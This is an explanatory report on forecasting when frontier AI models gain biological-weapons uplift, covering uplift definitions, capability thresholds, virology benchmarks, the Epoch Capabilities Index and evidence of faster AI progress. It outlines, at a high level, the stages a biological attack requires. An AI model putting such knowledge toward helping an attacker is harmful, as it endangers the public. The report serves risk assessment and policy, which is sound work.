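# The pace of frontier AI progress and forecasts of when biological-risk capabilities arrive

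## What a forecast of AI biological risk predicts

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned a US Senate subcommittee of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in every missing step in using biology to cause harm, unless someone put guardrails in place (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). That period has ended, and people still disagree about whether he was right. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what would count as the warning coming true, which could be a high score on a biology exam, a beginner's success in a laboratory, a company's decision or an actual attack.

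### The models and the people who use them

Most forecasts of AI biological risk are about large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks by operating other programs. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so the term covers different systems each year. When Amodei testified, Anthropic had just released Claude 2. A forecast about frontier models two or three years ahead is about systems that nobody has built yet.

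Developers train *biological design models* on protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, and scientists use them to predict how a molecule will fold or to propose new ones. Using these tools takes expertise. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in one tool's database and making little of the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports the view of experts at a June 2025 roundtable that general-purpose models may lower the barriers for many people, while design tools may expand what skilled people can attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review for policymakers, explains that this distinction is fading because language models can now run design tools on a user's behalf.

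*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Researchers separate *novice uplift*, for people without training in the field, from *expert uplift*, for trained specialists, but they do not agree on who is a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which describes a study at Amazon, limited the biological part to people who had passed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but had not finished a biology degree. Anthropic's threshold for help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" gives an undergraduate science degree as its example, so it covers new biology graduates, whom Amazon's study excluded.

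A forecast could change depending on which users it considers. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Specialists working in their own field probably gain speed and breadth more than new competence. A state laboratory may see the smallest relative gain, but even a modest improvement there could have larger consequences because it already has the staff and equipment.

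A forecast also has to distinguish known weapons from novel ones. Anthropic uses a separate threshold for each. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and deploying known types of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Under the definition in Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model would cross CB-2 if it could stand in for the specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of such weapons. Novelty also comes in degrees. Designing a working protein, generating a whole genome, building a viable organism and making one that harms people are separate achievements. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had taken a novel human pathogen from AI design through experimental validation.

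### What an attack would require

An attacker would need to know what to make and how, obtain materials and equipment, have laboratory skills, produce enough of the agent, and have a way to release it. The attacker would also have to stay safe and avoid detection throughout.

A language model helps most directly with knowledge. It can gather scattered information, fit it to a user's circumstances and explain why a procedure failed. It cannot supply equipment or regulated materials, though it may help with planning and logistics. How far it can make up for a lack of laboratory skill is disputed. Much of that skill is *tacit knowledge*, practical ability that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats the skill to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices, and stresses that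 executing a dangerous design is much harder than describing it with a model's help. But models do supply some tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that they can troubleshoot laboratory work, including through video and audio as the work proceeds, and Chan and colleagues cite a recent analysis according to which the whole barrier is overstated.

An attacker who succeeds at every earlier step can still fail at releasing the weapon. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. According to Transformer, the toll of this chemical attack could have been in the hundreds or thousands if the group had not bungled the dispersal. Most evaluations of AI models focus on design and production in a laboratory. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, told Transformer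 that the operational side of such weapons is less well understood.

A biological attack requires motive as well as skill, and motive seems to be scarce. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. If skilled people rarely want to carry out such an attack, the main worry about novice uplift is that AI could help someone who already has the intent but lacks the skill.

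### Four events that could count as arrival

A model may outscore experts on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Observers usually see this event first, since a developer can run the test as soon as a model is ready. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. A score like that is good evidence that the model can answer well-framed questions, but much weaker evidence that a beginner would know what to ask or could act on the reply.

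People with a model may do measurably better in a *randomised controlled trial*, an experiment that assigns participants by chance to work with or without it. The trial tests the person and the model together, so its result can differ from the model's own score. In a study of novices on biology tasks, Scale AI reported that the best model working alone often outperformed novices who had help from models. Gupta and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted attack plans as equal to those of an expert teacher, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. Law and treaties restrict research on the real task, so researchers run trials on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to infer how people would perform on the real task.

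A developer may announce that a model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer requires stronger *safeguards*. Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening questions and answers with automatic classifiers, or restricting access. Anthropic (2023) set out such a scheme in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In practice, companies have tended to announce that they are unsure whether a model has reached a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, and OpenAI described similar steps that year as precautionary. The date of such a decision marks when a company stopped being confident that the ability was absent, which may be well before anyone can demonstrate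 that it is present. Developers can also change the thresholds, as Anthropic did with its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026.

A forecast may also predict real-world misuse of a model, which can range from a suspicious question to an attack with casualties. According to an early 2026 article in Transformer, there were no known AI-enabled biological attacks. If one happened, investigators would have to judge whether the attacker could have carried it out without the model.

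These events can fall years apart, in almost any order. A laboratory trial takes far longer than a benchmark, and publication adds more delay. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A cautious developer, however, can act before any trial has reported. Misuse requires a person with the motive and the materials, and safeguards that fail. The models of 2025 beat experts on tests, and several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices dangerous help. Participants in one Anthropic study did substantially better with a model on tasks that stood in for acquiring a weapon, but a laboratory trial with 153 novices, which Chan and colleagues summarise, found no significant improvement in completing the tasks. Whether the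 capability had arrived in 2025 therefore depends on whether it is judged by test scores or by that laboratory trial.

### Capability, harm and safeguards

A capability forecast covers what a model, or a person using one, could do. Forecasting harm also requires estimates of how many people would try to cause it, their chances of success and the defences they would meet. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates harm from a very large assumed jump in capability, in which AI enables another 10% of people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees to synthesise a fairly complex virus and also helps them plan an attack. On those assumptions, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong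 measured record of forecasting accuracy, reached similar median figures, all with high uncertainty.

Forecasts that give a harm a low yearly probability take a very long time to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several specified abilities. If the risk stays constant from year to year, the probability of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% at a yearly risk of 0.3% and about 86% at 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore do little to show which figure is right, even though one is five times the other.

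Forecasts also differ in what they assume about safeguards. Amodei's warning was about what might happen without appropriate guardrails, and it concerned the "technical capability" to conduct an attack. The absence of an attack therefore does not refute it. Neither does a public chatbot's refusal to answer dangerous questions, since the underlying model may still be able to answer them. A fair test uses a version of the model without safeguards, which developers call "helpful-only" and keep for evaluation. Anthropic used one for much of its biological testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores.

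An unconditional forecast, by contrast, is about what will actually happen, with whatever safeguards companies and governments adopt. It can prove wrong because the safeguards worked. The two kinds of forecast differ less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

*'Operationalizable' questions* recommends that people who write forecasting questions use the "clairvoyance test" proposed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will AI help people make biological weapons?" fails, but a question about whether a model will beat the average virologist on a specific test by a specific date passes.

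Forecast questions often fail because a verb is vague. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether the driverless-car company Waymo will "expand" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, events that are months apart. "Able to help" is at least as vague. Vague probabilities cause similar problems. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* recounts that when the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked people what odds they attached to one verbal estimate of the chance of an invasion, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Amodei's "substantial risk" is similarly open to interpretation.

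Stating a forecast as a probability makes it easier to evaluate, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was right. A prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down a health-care law, and the court upheld it. The forecast left a 25% chance of that outcome, so the ruling did not show that the forecast was wrong. Forecasters therefore score many predictions together. A common method, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the market's forecast would contribute a squared difference of 0.75², or about 0.56.

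A precisely worded forecasting question can still fail to measure what matters. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A forecast tied to a biology benchmark carries a similar risk, since the score may be clear but have little bearing on what people can do in a laboratory. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasts of rare catastrophes are harder still to assess, because feedback arrives slowly and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. They propose measuring how well forecasters predict one another's judgements, alongside ordinary accuracy scores.

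The result of an upcoming experiment is more practical to forecast. In August 2025 the research group Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about a randomised trial of novices doing molecular biology with and without language models. Active Site wanted superforecasters and experts to predict the result, and to record beforehand how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. The trial would produce numbers within months, so the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* could compare the predictions with the novices' actual performance.

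## How fast frontier models are improving

Anyone predicting the result of a trial like Active Site's has to guess how capable the models will be when it runs, and that guess matters more for longer-range forecasts. When Amodei testified in July 2023, the strongest public model was OpenAI's GPT-4. It scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 174. Forecasters extend trends like this one to estimate when a dangerous ability will arrive, so they need to know how Epoch AI calculates the scores and why they have risen.

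### Compute, algorithms and post-training

Developers build a language model in stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. *Post-training* turns that predictor into an assistant that can follow instructions, reason through problems and use software. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that post-training mostly draws out abilities the pretrained model already has.

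*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The supply of chips that perform these operations is growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But companies divide this supply among training runs, experiments and serving customers, and most keep the size of individual runs secret.

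Anthropic broke with that practice in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Outsiders had assumed more. For example, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had speculated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, took about 10^27. He may still be right, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's releases. But a forecaster who expected every advance to need a 10^27-operation run would have been wrong. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a legal threshold of 10^26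 operations could miss some capable models. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

McCandlish also attributes much of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and not only to more compute. Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same ability a year later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the saving at about sixfold a year. They start from the observation that, among models trained with the same recipe, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

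C = k ln F + b

Here C is the model's ability, F is the number of training operations, k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues measured an average k of 0.168 within three generations of Meta's Llama models. They then calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year for frontier models, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10^26 operations to reach this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and less than 3 × 10^24 the year after.

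The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. The Llama 3.1 models alone give a saving of about twentyfold a year, and estimates across the three families range from no saving to fiftyfold. The saving may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many techniques behave this way, a rate measured at the frontier overstates how much someone with a small budget gains.

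On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3. With k at 0.168, the remaining 0.25 units correspond to training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic, at least, has recently relied less on compute than these figures imply.

Post-training has contributed a great deal to progress that pretraining statistics don't capture. Developers track pretraining by its *loss*, which measures error in predicting text, so lower is better. Kaplan compared the losses of successive models with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149, while GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only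 137. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

If developers can add 20 points of ability without changing the pretrained model much, a safety test of a model at release gives only a lower bound on what the same pretrained model could do after more training.

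### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so their scores would not show which was better. The same is true of o1 and o3 on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, where both would get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch AI uses for the ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who have taken different exams.

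The method assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

P is the chance of success, C is the model's ability and D is the difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues apply the formula to whole benchmarks and treat P as the model's average score.

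Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 2.0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3.5, and both have a slope of 3. The formula then predicts these scores:

| Model ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 5% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 18% |
| 3.5 | 99% | 50% |

Each row represents the same half-unit improvement. On the easy benchmark, this raises the score by 32 percentage points at first but only 4 by the end, so someone watching only that test would think progress had stalled. On the hard benchmark, the same steady improvement looks like a sudden acceleration.

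The formula can also estimate a model's ability from its score. A model that scores 82% on the easy benchmark has an ability of about 2.5. If a newer model has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 18%, its ability is about 3.0. The newer model is therefore half a unit ahead, even though the two models share no benchmark.

Nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the models' abilities and the benchmarks' slopes. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The calculation starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. It then adjusts all of them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. This works only because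 enough models have been scored on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

The predictions depend only on the difference between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding one to every ability and difficulty would leave them unchanged. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Epoch AI rescales the results for its public index, the ECI, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model that scores 174 is not 16% more capable than one that scores 150. Some critics also doubt that ability has a true unit of measurement.

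A single score also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than their overall ability predicted. The benchmarks in the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model could be much better or worse at biology than its ECI score suggests.

### The trend since 2023

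The best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues found that growth sped up at the same point, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, or from roughly 8 ECI points a year to 16. The change came a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

The exact month of the acceleration deserves little weight. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Scores for early models are also imprecise, and GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 133. It is easier to believe that some acceleration happened in 2024, because a separate measure based on the length of tasks also shows an acceleration of about 40% in October of that year.

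In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that frontier models' scores had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two models have since beaten that pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. A line that starts at o1-preview's score of 135 and rises 14 points a year would reach only about 165 by November 2026, which would put Fable 5.2 about eight months ahead of that line. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point.

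### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put together three sets of mostly software tasks, ranging from jobs that take a few seconds to research problems that might take an expert eight hours. METR timed skilled people on the tasks and then had models attempt them. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

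Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 about 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 about 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon doubled roughly every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and roughly every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon well, so the two measures give largely similar rankings of models and similar gaps between them.

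The last of those doublings is doubtful because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to find where the newest models start to fail. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest it had. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a time horizon of about 6 hours, so Opus 4.6's could be anywhere from slightly shorter to about eleven times as long. The same task set had shown an acceleration in 2024, but METR could not use it to tell reliably whether another began in 2026.

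METR's tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, and nearly all take place on a computer. Growing cells or fixing a failed experiment involves physical skill and long waits for unclear results, so a 12-hour time horizon in software does not mean a model can guide a beginner through 12 hours of lab work.

### Whether progress has sped up again

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most of those benchmarks are internal, and the scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Anthropic's models rose along a nearly straight line on this index for years, until Mythos Preview.

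*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. The old trend of 15 to 16 points a year would have added fewer than 3 points in that time, so Mythos Preview scored more than 5 points above it. Anthropic said it could trace the gains to human research done without significant help from AI. Nine days later, the company announced Claude Opus 4.7, whose score was back on the old trend.

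One unusual model can change a growth rate dramatically, depending on where the analyst starts the new trend. If it starts at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, the rate rises to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. In April 2026 nobody could tell whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

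METR researchers spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

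METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's research use of AI mostly involves assisting human researchers. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly and faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

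Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company has good reason to buy more of it when its researchers become more productive. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both effective labour and research compute therefore doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.46. Allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His argument is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since compute for experiments is a separate budget. It affects forecasts because an acceleration that needs ever more chips is easier to slow down than one that AI can sustain without them.

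Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published report because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them harder to check.

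Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to additional compute and organisational investment.

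Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. METR counted systems that Anthropic had built but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated the pace at about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and METR's data from the newest models raised that to 1.9. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public releases could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the underlying rate had not changed.

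The two companies also use different indices, so a steady line on one does not contradict a steeper line on the other. METR's comparison period matters because, as METR acknowledges, progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR also acknowledges that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. The companies were answering partly different questions, since DeepMind's report was about whether AI was speeding up its research. A company can have an above-trend model for other reasons, as DeepMind said of Argon.

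It is also quite possible that Anthropic has sped up more than DeepMind. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that DeepMind gains much less from AI assistance because its models are weaker at coding and at acting as agents. The essay also estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 15% to 20%, since engineering is one part of the labour and labour is one input among several. A large gain in programming can therefore be hard to see in a company's overall progress. DeepMind's position may have shifted since October. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

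The evidence that Anthropic sped up in 2026 is fairly strong, since it comes from outside reviewers with unusual access and is consistent with Fable 5.2's high public score. There is much less evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace. The difference matters for forecasts because a capability 28 ECI points away would take two years to reach at 14 points a year, but only one year at 28.

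### How far open-weight models trail

Users can remove many of an open-weight model's safeguards, so access controls on a closed model work only until an open-weight model is equally capable.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. This gap is not strictly one for open-weight models, because some Chinese models are closed, but the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025 all came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

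Those scores also allow a direct estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind. DeepSeek-R1 overtook o1-preview in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released it. The full version of o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and the first open-weight model to match it was one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, seven months later in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025 and was still ahead of every open-weight model on the list eight months later. The margins of error overlap, so the Qwen3 model may have been as capable as o3. A lag of four to eight months, or slightly more, fits all three cases and agrees with ChinaTalk's figure.

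If that lag holds, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed model released in December 2026 would appear in a downloadable model around the middle of 2027. That date depends on open-weight developers catching up in biology as quickly as they do in general, which they may not. In computer security, they are already close enough to cause concern. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each.

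The delay is longer when measured from when an ability first exists inside a company. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's index. Anthropic could discover a dangerous ability in the model and prepare for it before the public could use it.

The lag also depends on what the leading companies do. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and read published research. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without a leader to follow. If American companies waited longer to release new models, their competitors would have less to learn from, and comparable open-weight models would probably take longer to appear.

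## Biology tests taken by models alone

Because a model's ECI score may be a poor guide to its ability in biology, evaluators also test biology directly. They usually use benchmarks and compare the model's score with human specialists' scores. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are the only evaluations that make it easy to compare models from different companies and years.

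### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether a model could help a virologist whose experiment had failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience wrote more than 500 questions, drawing on problems from their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The test excludes general molecular biology and a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

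Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024. For a human baseline, SecureBio gave 36 virologists questions from the areas each considered their strongest. The virologists, who could use the internet, scored 22.1% on average.

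That figure understates how good virologists are at their jobs. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The virologist will get all six right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone who judges each statement correctly 87% of the time will get all six right about 43% of the time. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore turn a moderate difference in error rates per statement, 22% against 13%, into a twofold difference in scores.

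In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test. It beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Because the answer key reflects what several virologists agreed on, SecureBio interprets the result as showing that o3 is unusually good at finding the expert consensus, which individual experts often miss. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask several colleagues, and o3's advice resembles what that group might suggest, so a team would be a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

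Models outscored the typical expert well before anyone knew it. When SecureBio tested older models, it found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already beat the median virologist. Google released that model in February 2024, 14 months before SecureBio announced its results and several months before the first reasoning models came out.

### Older tests and the British government's results

Lennart Justen's 2025 study, *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, covers a longer period and more kinds of biology. Justen tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times per model to reduce the effect of chance. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold over the period. That part leaves out the image questions, so its scores are not comparable with o3's 43.8%.

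Ho and Berg combined Justen's data with developers' own results and found that most public biology benchmarks had *saturated*, meaning the best models scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate them. In early 2023, models had mostly scored below experts. The saturated tests included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which asks textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge, and much of LAB-Bench, which asks multiple-choice questions about research tasks such as handling DNA sequences and reading figures. On WMDP, OpenAI's o1 scored about 87%, against 60% for experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Ho and Berg consider much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets tacit knowledge.

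A benchmark's average can hide progress on its hardest questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, the exam-scoring method that the ECI resembles, to analyze individual tasks. Many of the tasks are no longer informative about the newest models, but recent models have improved on difficult ones that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risk.

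The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on more than 280 open-ended biology questions, covering topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. It keeps the questions private, which makes it less likely that models have seen the answers in training. People with relevant doctorates scored 38%. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the models of 2022 at 40% below that baseline, a score of about 23%. Models first passed the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model was 60% above them, with a score of about 61%. SecureBio's date for Gemini 1.5 Pro passing experts is almost the same, although the two organisations used different questions and different experts.

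Models then gained more practical abilities. In mid-2024 the institute found the first model that beat experts at troubleshooting, and in late 2024 models began writing laboratory protocols that its graders considered feasible. The institute carried out some of these protocols in a laboratory to check the grading. Models took longer to become good at interpreting images. Until mid-2025 their advice on photographs of laboratory problems was far worse than a doctoral student's, but then they overtook the experts at this as well. Other language models grade many of the institute's tests, and the institute is still working on how to check their grading.

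### Scores in 2026

The scores below are for the full VCT, including the image questions. The Claude Opus 4.5 score comes from *Biological weapons development* by TakeoverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities. The other scores come from SecureBio's testing.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
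| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
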